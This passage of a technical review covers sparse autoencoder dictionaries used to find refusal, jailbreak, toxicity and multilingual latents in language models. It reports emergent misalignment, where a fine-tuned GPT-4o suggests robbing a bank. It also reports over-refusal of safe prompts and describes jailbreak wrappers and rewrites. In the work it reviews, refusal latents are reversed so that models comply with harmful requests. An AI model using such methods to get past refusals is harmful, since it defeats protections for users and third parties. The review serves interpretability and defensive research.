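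The gap was much wider for refusals. The researchers computed the refusal direction from 64 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, at the last token of the prompt, and tried to reconstruct it from each dictionary's latents. The chat dictionary's reconstruction was closer in both direction and length. When they used only the latents that contributed most, they needed more than 32 from the Pile dictionary to outperform one from the chat dictionary. Two dictionaries that differ modestly in explained variance can therefore differ greatly in how well they capture a single behavior.

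The top latents also differed in meaning, judging by the passages that activated them most in about 4 million tokens of chat data. The researchers caution that they looked at these passages only briefly.

| Dictionary | Harmful minus harmless | Where the latent was most active |
|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | 1.55 | Chat markers at the end of a harmful request, just before a refusal |
| LMSYS | 0.92 | The same, often with sexual content |
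| LMSYS | −0.79 | Chat markers at the end of a harmless request |
| Pile | 1.18 | Chat markers, often at the end of the model's reply |
| Pile | 0.99 | Line breaks and some markers, often in text about chemistry |
| Pile | −0.84 | Chat markers at the end of a harmless request |

The Pile latent closest to the refusal direction was a general harm latent, active on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists". In a causal test, the chat dictionary's best refusal latent also had more influence on whether the model refused than the Pile dictionary's did.

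The researchers attribute this to frequency, because the Pile contains plenty of text about harm but few harmful instructions. By the rule of thumb from Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries, a concept has an even chance of getting its own latent in a dictionary with 32,768 live latents if it appears on about one token in 33,000. Suppose a conversation averages 500 tokens and one conversation in 50 contains a harmful request. The end of a harmful request then appears once in 25,000 tokens, which is just often enough for an even chance. In the Pile it would be far rarer, even if every document were placed in the user's turn.

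### The text mattered more than the model version

The researchers trained two more dictionaries on the base version of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, with the same tokens, formatting and settings, to separate the effect of the text from that of the model. They tested all four against the chat model's refusal direction. The dictionary trained on the base model's activations on chat transcripts reconstructed this direction better than the one trained on the chat model's activations on the Pile, and its closest latent was nearer to the direction. Galichin and colleagues found a similar pattern in larger models, where switching from pretraining text to chats reduced their dictionaries' accuracy more than switching from the base model to the chat model.

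A dictionary trained on only the users' instructions, about 100 million tokens, still beat the Pile dictionary, which had four times as much data, so the replies in the transcripts were not essential. This makes sense for a direction computed at the end of the prompt, but we can infer little from it about concepts that become active during a reply.

The researchers acknowledged that they studied one small model and one kind of dictionary, and trained only one dictionary on each dataset. Training only one matters because dictionaries that differ only in their random seed can have quite different latents. Three dictionaries trained on LMSYS text reconstructed the refusal direction better than the chat model's Pile dictionary did, but even if the text made no difference, the Pile dictionary would have a one-in-four chance of coming last. The 32-to-1 difference is harder to attribute to chance,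 but the researchers did not measure how much it varies between runs.

### OpenAI's persona latents

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports an encouraging result with pretraining text alone. Emergent misalignment is a model's tendency to behave badly on unrelated questions after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad answers. For example, when OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance and then asked it for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank.

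They trained their dictionary on activations from the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model. They used only documents from the pretraining distribution because they expected the representations that shape how a model generalizes to form during pretraining. They then applied it, without further training, to chat versions of GPT-4o before and after the bad fine-tuning.

To find the relevant latents, the researchers ran 44 test prompts through both versions and measured how much each latent's average strength rose. They took the 1,000 latents with the largest increases and strengthened each one in the original GPT-4o to see whether its answers became misaligned, limiting the strength so that at most 10% of the answers became incoherent. This left ten latents. Weakening them could also reduce misbehavior in the fine-tuned models.

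The most effective of the ten latents, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" latent, was active in web text on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chats, it was most active on offensive passages and on jailbreaks, especially those that ask the model to play a character. Several of the others concerned sarcasm, including satirical bad advice and sarcastic dialogue in fiction. In their tests, the increase in the toxic persona latent's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. Its activation also rose noticeably when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, even though their evaluation found no misaligned answers at that level.

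Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns many kinds of characters in pretraining and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the characters that would give such answers. If so, the concepts that explain the misbehavior were already in the pretraining documents, and it made sense to look for them with a dictionary trained on those documents.

### Why both results can be true

The refusal experiment and the persona study differ in much more than their text. Their dictionaries had almost the same sparsity but very different sizes.

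| | Pile dictionary for Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat | OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Latents | 32,768 | 2.1 million |
| Training tokens | 400 million | 136 billion |
| Active latents per token | 63 on the Pile | 64 |
| Goal | A latent for refusal | Any latents that control misbehavior |

OpenAI's dictionary had 64 times as many latents and was trained on 340 times as much data. If most of its latents were live, then by the Sonnet rule a concept that appears on one token in about 2 million would have an even chance of getting its own latent. Such a concept would appear about 65,000 times in OpenAI's training run but only about 190 times in 400 million tokens. Computation grows with the number of latents times the number of tokens, so OpenAI's run took roughly 20,000 times as much, before allowing for any difference in the length of the activations.

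The concepts were probably also more common in pretraining text. Fiction, reviews and online arguments are full of villains and sarcasm, but harmful requests to an assistant appear mainly in chats. A dictionary trained on pretraining text can learn a latent for cruel characters, but it may see too few examples of an assistant about to decline a request to learn one for refusal.

The goals also differed. OpenAI's researchers could start with 1,000 candidate latents and keep whichever ones worked. They found that no single latent reproduced the full pattern of misbehavior in any fine-tuned model. Strengthening the toxic persona latent led to more recommendations of illegal acts but no more factual errors, though a satire latent could produce those. The refusal experiment measured how well a few latents could match one known direction. A general-purpose dictionary can do well at the first task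 and poorly at the second. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, 64 base-model latents controlled refusals even though none came close to the refusal direction.

Neither study can show which of these differences matters most. Wang and colleagues used a single dictionary, so their result shows that pretraining text was sufficient in this case but not that it was better than chat transcripts. They also describe their case as relatively easy, because they already knew the misbehavior, could easily elicit it and compared models before and after a brief fine-tuning. Longer and broader fine-tuning may change a model so much that a standard dictionary no longer suits it. A more direct test, proposed in the refusal study, is to repeat its measurements on the public dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B, which have up to about a million latents. If the wider dictionaries had a good refusal latent, width would explain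 the gap.

### Sequential training on larger chat models

The comparison between the Pile and chat transcripts has a successor on larger models. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Block*, first released as *Training Superior Sparse Autoencoders for Instruct Models*, trained dictionaries on seven chat models from the Llama and Qwen families, including Llama 3.1 8B. They compared three ways of preparing the data, with 40.96 million tokens for each:

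- Join Pile documents together and cut the result into blocks of 2,048 tokens.
- Do the same with conversations from five public collections.
- Run each conversation through the model separately in its chat format, cutting it off at 8,192 tokens.

The last method, Finetuning-aligned Sequential Training (FAST), is meant to keep unrelated text out of the model's context. When a block contains the end of one conversation and the start of another, attention lets the first influence the activations of the second. The dictionary then learns partly from activations that would not occur in a real conversation.

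The table shows errors for Qwen 2.5 7B on the special tokens that structure a conversation, and the clarity of latents in Llama 3.2 3B. Li and colleagues reported the errors on a logarithmic scale, but the table gives them as multiples of the lowest error in each column. GPT-4o rated the clarity of each latent from 1 to 5 based on the five passages that activated it most, and the table gives the share of latents rated 4 or 5.

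| Training data | Error on special tokens, ReLU | Error on special tokens, JumpReLU | Latents with a clear pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pile, in blocks | 23 | 54 | 7.0% |
| Conversations, in blocks | 1.8 | 3.2 | 10.2% |
| Conversations, separately | 1 | 1 | 21.1% |

On special tokens, switching from Pile text to conversations reduced error more than separating the conversations did, but separating them improved feature clarity more. The gains were much smaller on ordinary tokens. For a ReLU dictionary on Llama 3.2 3B, the squared error over all tokens was about 20% higher after training on blocks of Pile text than on separate conversations, and 2% higher after training on blocks of conversations.

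The different cutoffs do not explain the advantage. Li and colleagues trained another dictionary on Llama 3.1 8B with each conversation cut off at 2,048 tokens, the same length as the blocks. The dictionary trained on conversations joined into blocks still had about 1.5 times the error over all tokens and about 6 times the error on special tokens.

They explain the advantage with the gradient signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the average training update with how much the updates vary:

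$$GSNR = \frac{\|\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{g}]\|^2}{\text{Var}(\mathbf{g})}$$

Here $\mathbf{g}$ is the gradient from one batch. If the unrelated text adds noise that averages to zero and is independent of the useful part of the gradient, it increases the denominator of the ratio but not the numerator. At the start of training on Llama 3.1 8B, the ratio was 0.50 for separate conversations and about 0.25 for both kinds of block. Putting 512 unrelated tokens in front of each conversation lowered the ratio, which supports this explanation. Li and colleagues measured the ratio only over the first 100 steps. Noise that averages to zero should mainly slow training, so a longer run might close part of the gap. If the unrelated text instead shifts the activations in a consistent direction, more training would not remove the error.

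These results extend the first half of the 2024 finding, that dictionaries trained on chat transcripts describe chats better, to models with up to 8 billion parameters. Li and colleagues evaluated the dictionaries on 5,000 conversations held back from the same collections, so, as in the earlier cross-evaluation, the chat-trained dictionaries had the advantage of being tested on data similar to their training data. Li and colleagues measured reconstruction and clarity, so their results do not show whether the advantage for refusal latents also holds in larger models. The training runs were also short, and Ghosh and colleagues found that many latents are not yet reproducible at that length.

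### Refusal latents from web text

Some later evidence conflicts with the second half of the finding. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained JumpReLU dictionaries on the chat versions of three Qwen3 models, using only FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. To find a refusal latent, they ran one harmful request and a refusal through the model and chose a latent that was often and strongly active on the words of the refusal. They then strengthened that latent while the model answered prompts from several test sets.

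In Qwen3 4B, this raised the refusal rate on the unsafe prompts of XSTest, a test for excessive refusals, from 68.5% to 95.0%. But it also raised the rate on safe prompts from 3.2% to 51.6%. Strengthening a random latent instead cut refusals of unsafe prompts to 2.3%. In the smaller Qwen3 1.7B, the effect was weaker but more selective: refusals rose from 59.5% to 76.0% on unsafe prompts and from 4.4% to 9.6% on safe ones.

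A dictionary trained on web pages can therefore contain a latent that makes a chat model refuse more often. This does not directly contradict the 2024 comparison, because He and colleagues had no dictionary trained on chats. They also counted any reply with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI" as a refusal, so a latent for apologetic or formal wording could raise their score without representing a decision to refuse.

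This also matters for refusals of factual questions. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) asked Qwen3 1.7B factual questions, many about events after its training data ended. The model sometimes declined to answer and sometimes confabulated, giving a confident wrong answer. Kazei examined the difference with a dictionary from *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set that the Qwen team trained on its own pretraining data. The dictionary, trained on the base model, split the direction for declining among several latents, including ones for the usual opening of a refusal, apology, official language and hedging.

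Strengthening the latent for refusal openings made the start of a refusal the most likely next token on all 30 questions Kazei tested, but only about a third of these openings led to a reply that counted as a refusal. Forcing the model to begin with the same words, without changing any activations, gave the same rate. The latent therefore seems to control how the reply begins more than whether the model goes on to refuse. Checking replies only for typical refusal phrases would not have revealed this difference. The result may differ for harmful requests.

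Kazei found no concentrated latent for confabulation. Confabulation may be what the model does by default when it lacks a fact and nothing makes it decline, so the missing latent need not indicate a coverage gap.

### When general-purpose text is enough

General-purpose text is most promising for behaviors whose main ingredients are common on the web. The Qwen team tested this with toxic language in Qwen3 1.7B and Qwen3 8B. They compared 2,000 toxic texts with 2,000 clean ones and chose the few latents that were active on a larger share of the toxic texts. They labeled a new text toxic if any chosen latent was active on any token. On 1,000 new English texts, this rule reached an F1 score above 0.90 out of 1 in both models. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are toxic with the share of toxic texts that the rule catches. The team trained no classifier and added no toxic text to the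 dictionaries' training mix.

General-purpose text also helps when nobody knows what to look for. Wang and colleagues repeated the first step of their search without the 44 test prompts, comparing latents only on the text they had used for fine-tuning. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the 100 with the largest increases. A dictionary trained only on conversations might have lacked some of these latents or had only narrower versions of them. Pretraining documents also helped in interpreting them, because passages of fiction and satire showed what the latents had in common.

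With pretraining text, capturing a rare behavior in chats can require an impractically wide dictionary. Chat transcripts are better for a small project that needs latents for how a model treats requests, and the refusal experiment suggests that this holds even with base-model activations. However, a dictionary trained on chat transcripts covers everything else less well. The choice of data also depends on how the dictionary is judged. Ghosh and colleagues found that random samples of activations generally gave better reconstructions, while samples chosen for diversity often gave latents that were easier to interpret automatically.

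Mixing pretraining text with chat transcripts is a compromise. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a dictionary for Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, whose training data included 86.01% web text, 5.59% LMSYS conversations, 4.80% ChatGPT conversations from WildChat, and 1.45% examples of toxic statements about demographic groups. The researchers found several latents in the dictionary that made the model refuse more when strengthened. In a similar test on Llama 3.1 8B, stronger settings made the model refuse more unsafe prompts, but also made it refuse more safe ones and lowered its scores on general benchmarks.

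Mixing pretraining text with chat logs increases the dictionary size needed to learn rare chat features, and the Sonnet rule can be used to estimate by how much. In the earlier illustration, the end of a harmful request appeared on one token in 25,000 of chat text. If chat logs make up about 10% of the mix, as in the Phi-3 dictionary, it appears on about one token in 240,000. The dictionary would then need about 240,000 live latents for an even chance of learning it, compared with 25,000 for a dictionary trained only on chats. A small share of chat logs therefore works well for common features of conversation but much less well for the rare requests that a model refuses.

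## Harmful requests, jailbreaks and red-team prompts

A researcher who needs more refusals than chat logs contain can add collections of harmful requests, most of which are meant to test whether a model refuses them. In the earlier illustration, a harmful request ended once in 25,000 tokens of chat text. If harmful prompts average 25 tokens, a collection of them has such an ending every 25 tokens, and making it 1% of the training mix raises the frequency to about one in 2,500. By the rule of thumb from Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries, a dictionary with 2,500 live latents would then have an even chance of learning one for these endings.

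Finding enough different prompts is the harder problem. In a run of 400 million tokens, 1% is 4 million tokens, or 160,000 prompts of 25 tokens each. AdvBench, one of the most widely used collections, has about 500 harmful instructions. Repeating each of them 320 times would reach 160,000, but the dictionary would learn those 500 sentences rather than harmful requests in general.

### What the collections contain

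Collections such as AdvBench contain undisguised harmful requests, usually one sentence long. Do-Not-Answer sorts its requests into five risk areas, and AART uses a language model to generate requests that vary in topic, format and region.

Other collections contain requests disguised to get around a model's refusals. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes wrapper attacks, which place the original request inside a template, from rewriter attacks, which paraphrase it. WildJailbreak has plain and disguised prompts, with harmful and harmless versions of both.

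Multi-turn red-team dialogues record a tester's attempts to get harmful responses from a model. Preference datasets such as PKU-SafeRLHF pair each prompt with two responses and mark the better one, which is often a refusal.

| Collection | Concepts it could add | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | Harm topics, the state just before a refusal | Disguise, compliance |
| Disguised requests | Role-play and other pretexts, the state just before compliance | Refusals, if the disguise works |
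| Red-team dialogues | Gradual escalation, refusing or giving way late in a conversation | Variety of ordinary conversation |
| Preference pairs | The wording of refusals and of harmful answers | Long conversations |

Ordinary chat logs are mostly harmless, but they cover far more subjects than harmful collections and include replies. Many harmful collections consist only of prompts, so they contain no examples of concepts that become active during a reply. A harmful request produces the internal state that precedes a refusal only if the model is about to refuse. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) found in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* that Llama 3.2 3B refused only 62.7% of their harmful prompts. Running the prompts through the model first and sorting them by its response shows how many refusals a collection adds.

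The dictionaries described below were trained on single prompts or single exchanges, so they offer little evidence about multi-turn dialogues.

### Training on red-team prompts alone

*LLMSymGuard* (Aswal and Hudelot, 2025), also circulated as *ConceptGuard*, trained a dictionary entirely on harmful prompts. It took 500 prompts each from Do-Not-Answer, AART and AdvBench and used GPT-4.1 to rewrite them as disguised, indirect questions. All the prompts began with "Okay, here is a hypothetical scenario". The dictionary had 8,192 latents and was trained on the attention output of the first block of Llama 3.2 1B.

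Aswal and Hudelot called a latent dead if its average strength over all tokens was at most 0.005, which left 473 active latents, or 6%. GPT-4.1 then helped sort these based on the 100 tokens that activated each one most strongly. It labeled 339 as junk, which responded to punctuation, common words or repeated phrases, and 134 as rich, which responded to meaningful content. One junk latent was strongest on the word "here", always in the shared opening.

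Aswal and Hudelot acknowledge that the threshold for dead latents may have removed some useful ones. A latent with strength 2 on one token in 1,000 has an average strength of 0.002 and would count as dead, even though it might track the kind of rare concept the dictionary was meant to find.

The rich latents did not separate the harm categories. Every one was strongly active on several categories, and 131 of the 134 were active on illegal and dangerous activities. Aswal and Hudelot attribute that count to the large number of prompt labels in the category, and a rough calculation supports them. They assigned categories from each latent's ten strongest prompts. If one prompt is enough to assign a category, and this category makes up 32% of the collection, a latent with no topic preference would still get the label with probability $1 - 0.68^{10}$, or 98%, which matches the observed share. The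 count therefore does not show that the dictionary learned much about illegal activities.

The latents also responded to harmless text. Aswal and Hudelot tested rules for blocking prompts on a set of 250 harmful and 250 harmless prompts. Blocking a prompt whenever any rich latent exceeded its threshold blocked 92.8% of the harmful prompts but also 91.2% of the harmless ones. Requiring eight rich latents to be active on the same token blocked 78.8% of the harmful prompts and 21.6% of the harmless ones. The latents were poor detectors of harm individually, but in combination they carried some information about it.

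Several design choices could explain these results. Training made only 300 updates and used 1.2 million tokens, or 150 per latent, compared with about 12,000 per latent in the 2024 refusal experiment on Qwen. The first attention block is an unlikely place to find a decision to refuse, and the data included only prompts that the model answered harmfully, so it offered few examples of the model deciding to refuse. The experiment is strong evidence that this setup fails, but weaker evidence about which part is at fault.

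### General text first, then safety data

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, avoided several of these problems by training in two stages. They studied reward models, which score responses and whose scores guide the training of chat models. Their reward models were versions of Llama 3.2 1B and 3B that they had fine-tuned on about 102,000 preference pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and WildGuardMix. The recipe for the dictionary was as follows:

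1. Train a TopK dictionary with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active per token, on 100 million tokens of OpenWebText2, a collection of web pages.
2. Fine-tune it on the same safety data as the reward model, using only the activation at the last token of each sentence.

The second stage is probably much smaller than the first. The pairs contain about 204,000 responses, and at ten sentences per response they would supply about 2 million activations, or 2% of the first stage.

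To find latents related to safety, Shi and colleagues added up each latent's strength over the preferred responses ($h_i^+$) and over the rejected ones ($h_i^-$) and computed

$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}$$

where $C$ is the average of $h^+ + h^-$ over all latents. GPT-4o rated how relevant the highest-ranked latents were to safety, and the researchers kept 32 with the top rating. The constant $C$ prevents nearly inactive latents from getting extreme scores, but it also works against rare concepts. If $C$ is 100, a latent with a total strength of 3 in preferred responses and 0 in rejected ones scores only 0.03.

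The selected latents included some for refusing illegal guidance, protecting personal data, insults and cybercrime. The latent for refusing illegal guidance was also active when a response wrongly refused to answer a question about making an animation from a cartoon for personal use, so it seems to track refusal more than harm. Another latent, labeled as concerning harmful content, was stronger in rejected responses, even though its text was about avoiding harm. In one example, the rejected response had refused to give tips for a video game. The latent may represent excessive caution, which would be hard to guess from its label.

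Shi and colleagues tested the 32 latents by scoring preference pairs with them. A pair scored high if the latents for safe behavior activated much more strongly in the preferred response than in the rejected one. They then reversed the labels of the highest-scoring pairs and trained new reward models. The table shows results for the 1B model on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. With no labels reversed, the model scored 92.3 on safety and 89.4 on general chat.

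| How the reversed pairs were chosen | Safety, 0.5% reversed | Safety, 5% reversed | Chat, 5% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 93.2 | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| By the reward model's own scores | 89.9 | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| By latents, general text only | 91.1 | 73.8 | 88.0 |
| By latents, both training stages | 83.1 | 71.8 | 91.3 |

The latents identified pairs that mattered for safety and had little effect on chat. The safety stage made a large difference when the researchers reversed 0.5% of the pairs but hardly any when they reversed 5%. A dictionary trained only on web text therefore had usable safety latents, and fine-tuning mainly improved the ranking of the most influential pairs.

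Removing the lowest-scoring pairs to clean the data helped less. Removing 4% raised the 1B model's safety score from 92.3 to 94.2. Removing pairs at random gave scores between 91.2 and 93.0 depending on the share removed, so part of the gain could be chance.

These latents come from a model that judges responses but does not write them. Someone studying refusals in a chat model could use the same two-stage recipe but would need to collect activations from that chat model. Training the dictionary and extracting the latents took only about 15 hours on a single consumer graphics card.

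### What ordinary dictionaries already capture

Other groups have studied refusals and jailbreaks using public dictionaries trained without special safety data. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied base-model dictionaries to the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They took the ten latents closest to the refusal direction at each layer, estimated how much each affected the first word of the reply, and kept the 20 with the largest effect overall. Reversing the sign of these latents' activations made the models comply with harmful requests.

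They then repeated the search for seven categories of harm. Seven latents in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in every category, and the researchers treated these as refusal latents and the rest as harm latents. Suppressing the harm latents cut the activation of the refusal latents by about half in both models, while suppressing random latents cut it by 5% in Gemma and 19% in Llama. This suggests that recognizing a harmful topic contributes to refusing but is a separate step. The refusal latents were strongest on the chat markers at the end of the prompt, as in the dictionary trained on chat logs in the 2024 Qwen experiment.

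Yeo and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite disguised WildJailbreak prompts in plainly harmful wording and kept those that the model then refused. The table shows how much weaker the latents were on the disguised prompts than on the plain ones.

| Model | Latents | Disguise succeeded | Disguise failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Refusal | 73% | 18% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Harm | 49% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Refusal | 40% | 10% |
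| Llama 3.1 8B | Harm | 10% | 5% |

In Llama, successful disguises weakened the refusal latents but left the harm latents almost unchanged. The model may therefore still have represented the harmful topic while complying.

In a later test in the same paper, Yeo and colleagues trained one probe on the refusal latents and another on the full activations, using plain prompts, and tested both on disguised harmful requests that the model had answered. They counted a probe as correct if it labeled the request harmless, because the model had not refused it. The latent probe scored 85% in Gemma and 66% in Llama, while the activation probe scored 52% and 3%. The refusal latents were therefore better for predicting whether the model would refuse. But the activation probe in Llama labeled 97% of the disguised requests harmful, which is what someone building a detector for harmful requests would want.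 This fits the Google DeepMind result that probes on activations recognized harmful intent in unfamiliar jailbreaks better than probes on latents did.

Assogba and colleagues used public dictionaries to make four chat models more resistant to jailbreaks. They compared the latents on the words of a harmful request with and without a jailbreak wrapper around it. They learned which latents to change from 2,020 such pairs covering five wrappers, then shifted those latents back toward their values on the plain request. The method also worked on a different wrapper, on rewritten requests and on attacks in which a language model kept refining the prompt. It generally preserved the models' other abilities better than the same kind of shift applied to the full activations.

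Effective protection often required changing tens to hundreds of latents. Assogba and colleagues suggest that earlier attempts failed because they changed only a few and relied too much on the latents' descriptions.

Chat data also helped Yeo and colleagues reconstruct Gemma's refusal direction. The base-model dictionary's reconstruction had a cosine similarity of 0.86 with the original, which rose to 0.98 after they fine-tuned the dictionary on LMSYS conversations. Both figures use the whole dictionary, so they are compatible with the earlier finding that 64 base-model latents reached only 0.51. The case for special data is therefore strongest when a researcher needs one or a few readable latents for a behavior, and weaker when a large group of latents will do.

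### Correcting narrow data

Anything that appears in every prompt is common enough to get its own latent. A template's latent is easy to recognize because its strongest tokens are nearly identical and appear at the same place in each prompt. Using many templates makes each one rarer, and putting harmless requests in the same templates helps the dictionary learn separate latents for the disguise and the harm. WildJailbreak's disguised harmless prompts serve this purpose. When choosing latents, Assogba and colleagues discarded any that changed in more than 95% of their pairs. This keeps researchers from mistaking a template latent for a jailbreak latent, but it cannot add a latent the dictionary never learned.

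Matching the number of harmful and harmless prompts helps but is not enough. Habibi and colleagues trained a BatchTopK dictionary with 12,288 latents on 67,109 prompts of each kind. Only 75 latents differed clearly in average strength between the two groups, and 50 of these were stronger on harmless prompts. One latent responded to requests for conspiracy stories among the harmful prompts and to requests to find subject lines in business emails among the harmless ones.

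The 75 latents also predicted refusals poorly. On a set of harmful prompts with equal numbers of refusals and compliant answers, a linear model using them was right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Several latents for harmful topics predicted compliance, including one for requests that characterize religious or ethnic groups, because the model often answered them. Choosing latents by comparing harmful with harmless prompts favors topic latents. Someone who wants a refusal latent should also compare harmful requests that the model refused with similar ones that it answered.

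The balance among harm categories also matters. A researcher can count the tokens in each category, cap the largest and collect more for the smallest. When labeling a latent, the researcher can compare each category's share of the prompts that activate it most strongly with that category's share of the whole collection. Seven drug prompts among a latent's top ten are evidence that it responds to drug content if drug prompts make up 10% of the collection, but not if they make up 70%.

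Narrow data can also split a concept too finely. Suppose a dictionary with 16,000 live latents trains only on harmful prompts of 25 tokens. By the Sonnet rule, anything that appears in one prompt out of 640 has an even chance of getting its own latent, which could include individual drugs or phrases. When refusals are split this way, each latent responds to refusals on one topic and none covers most refusals. A smaller dictionary or a larger share of general text should reduce splitting. Splitting matters less if the latents are used as a group. When Shi and colleagues changed the number of latents to 8,192 or 32,768, reversing 5% of the labels still lowered the safety score to between 65 and 72, but their method sums 32 latents, which would hide most splitting.

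Training on too few tokens causes the opposite problem. Many latents stay inactive and the others blend topics, as in the dictionary trained on 1,500 prompts. General text helps here too, because the dictionary learns a broad set of latents before the rare examples have to compete for any.

Test prompts should differ from the training prompts in more than wording. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a careful way to build such a test from 900 harmful and 900 harmless WildGuardMix prompts. The researchers grouped exact and near duplicates before splitting the data and kept all altered versions of a prompt on the same side of the split. They chose the latents and the decision threshold using only unaltered prompts, aiming to flag at most 5% of the harmless ones. Assogba and colleagues went further and held out whole families of attacks. A dictionary should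 pass the same kind of test. If a latent for disguised requests responds to wrappers from the dictionary's training data but not to a rewritten request, it has probably learned the wrappers.

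## Multilingual text and code

Most public collections of harmful requests are in English, but people also write to chat models in many other languages and in code. A dictionary trained on English learns a concept such as refusing only as it appears in English. It can therefore miss the concept in other languages or in code, even though the model may represent it in much the same way in every language.

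Suppose the model represents a concept in English as the sum of a shared direction and an English-specific one, each of length 1 and perpendicular to the other. In an English-only training mix the two always occur together, so the dictionary can represent both with one latent whose direction blends them. The projection onto that direction is 1.41 on English text but 0.71 on Swahili text, which has only the shared part, so a latent with a threshold of 1 would not activate on Swahili. A dictionary trained only on English is also unlikely to learn a latent for English itself, because anything present on every training token can go into the decoder's constant term $\mathbf{b}_{dec}$. The dictionary then adds that term to its reconstruction of Swahili too.

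*Gemma Scope* provides some evidence of such a weakness. Lieberum and colleagues measured the loss added by their sparse autoencoders on different parts of the Pile. It was lowest on a collection of mathematics problems, perhaps because these are so formulaic, and highest on Europarl, a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings. They suspect the Europarl result is due to their mostly English training text, but they did not train a multilingual autoencoder to check.

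### English-only and multilingual dictionaries compared

*Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) compares JumpReLU dictionaries trained on English Wikipedia alone with dictionaries trained on equal shares of Wikipedia in 21 languages, from English and Spanish to Maltese and Tibetan. The researchers trained both kinds on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, with the same design, settings and number of training steps. They selected 2.1 billion tokens for each kind, but a run of 30,000 steps of 4,096 tokens uses only about 123 million, or about 6 million per language in the multilingual runs.

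They then tested how well each dictionary could change the language of the model's output. For each language, they averaged the strength of every latent on sentences in that language and subtracted its average on the other languages, which gives a difference $w_i$ for latent $i$. While the model was writing, they added these differences, multiplied by a constant α, to the latents. They left the dictionary's reconstruction error in place, so the net change to the activation was

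$$\Delta\mathbf{x} = \alpha \sum_i w_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

This is a language direction rebuilt from latents, just as $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ is a rebuilt refusal direction.

In the main test, a prompt in one language, such as German, asked for a translation of an English sentence, and steering was meant to produce the translation in another language, such as Arabic. The test covered about 1,000 sentences and all pairings of 20 languages. A classifier identified the language of each output, and COMET, a neural measure that correlates well with human judgments, scored the translation.

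| Model and layer | Measure | 21 languages | English only | Public dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 14 | Output in the intended language | 54.4% | 52.2% | 45.0% |
| | Translation quality (COMET) | 73.6 | 73.2 | 61.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 13 | Output in the intended language | 58.2% | 62.1% | 0.5% |
| | Translation quality (COMET) | 66.3 | 60.4 | 9.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | Output in the intended language | 57.0% | 60.9% | 0.1% |
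| | Translation quality (COMET) | 73.3 | 71.6 | 2.7 |

The paper's charts show multilingual dictionaries making large gains over the public ones, *Gemma Scope* and Llama Scope, but matched English-only dictionaries achieve most of these gains too. In Gemma at layer 14, the multilingual dictionary beat *Gemma Scope* by 11.8 points on translation quality, and the English-only one beat it by 11.4. Multilingual training itself therefore added only 0.4 points of translation quality, along with 2.2 points of language accuracy. In Llama, it raised translation quality by 5.8 points at layer 13 and 1.7 points at layer 15, but lowered language accuracy by about 4 points at both layers. The paper concludes that multilingual dictionaries consistently beat English-only ones on both measures, but the Llama scores for language accuracy contradict this.

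A smaller test, in which the models summarized 108 English articles in five other languages, also gave mixed results. In Gemma at layer 14, multilingual training raised language accuracy from 42.9% to 48.3%, but *Gemma Scope* reached 57.7%. In Llama, it raised accuracy from 59.3% to 66.3% at layer 13 and lowered it from 44.5% to 30.5% at layer 15.

The researchers attribute Llama Scope's failure partly to English-heavy training data, but their own English-only dictionaries worked well on the same model, so the language mix is unlikely to be the main cause. They used one steering strength per model, which may not have suited public dictionaries whose latents have a different scale.

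The gains from multilingual text may be small because the test uses the differences in all latents, so no single latent has to represent a language. An English-only dictionary can approximate the direction for Turkish by combining many latents, none of which represents Turkish. Similarly, 64 latents together controlled refusals in Gemma 2 2B. The study is therefore weak evidence about whether multilingual text gives better latents for a rare behavior.

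The paper also proposes a way to choose a layer before training any dictionary. For each layer, it computes the language directions from the raw activations, correlates every pair of them, and calculates the share $f$ of the correlation matrix's total variance explained by its first principal component. The researchers recommend layers where $f$ is about 0.5, which they interpret as a balance between what languages share and what distinguishes them. This criterion gives layers 13 to 15 in Llama and layers 14 and 23 in Gemma. Layer 14 was the best of the five layers tested in Gemma for the new dictionaries, but at layer 23 only 24.3% of the multilingual dictionary's outputs were in the intended language.

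The interpretation of $f$ is also doubtful. Each direction is a difference from the other languages, so the directions sum to zero under suitable positive weights and cannot all point the same way. A high $f$ more likely means that the languages differ mainly along one line, with some at each end.

### Shared and language-specific latents

The Qwen team's toxicity test also covered 12 languages besides English. In *Qwen-Scope*, the team chose the ten latents that best separated toxic from clean text in each language and compared the lists, which overlapped most between European languages and in the middle layers. Latents chosen on English text worked well on Russian and French, less well on Arabic and Chinese, and worst on Amharic. Qwen3 8B did better across languages than Qwen3 1.7B.

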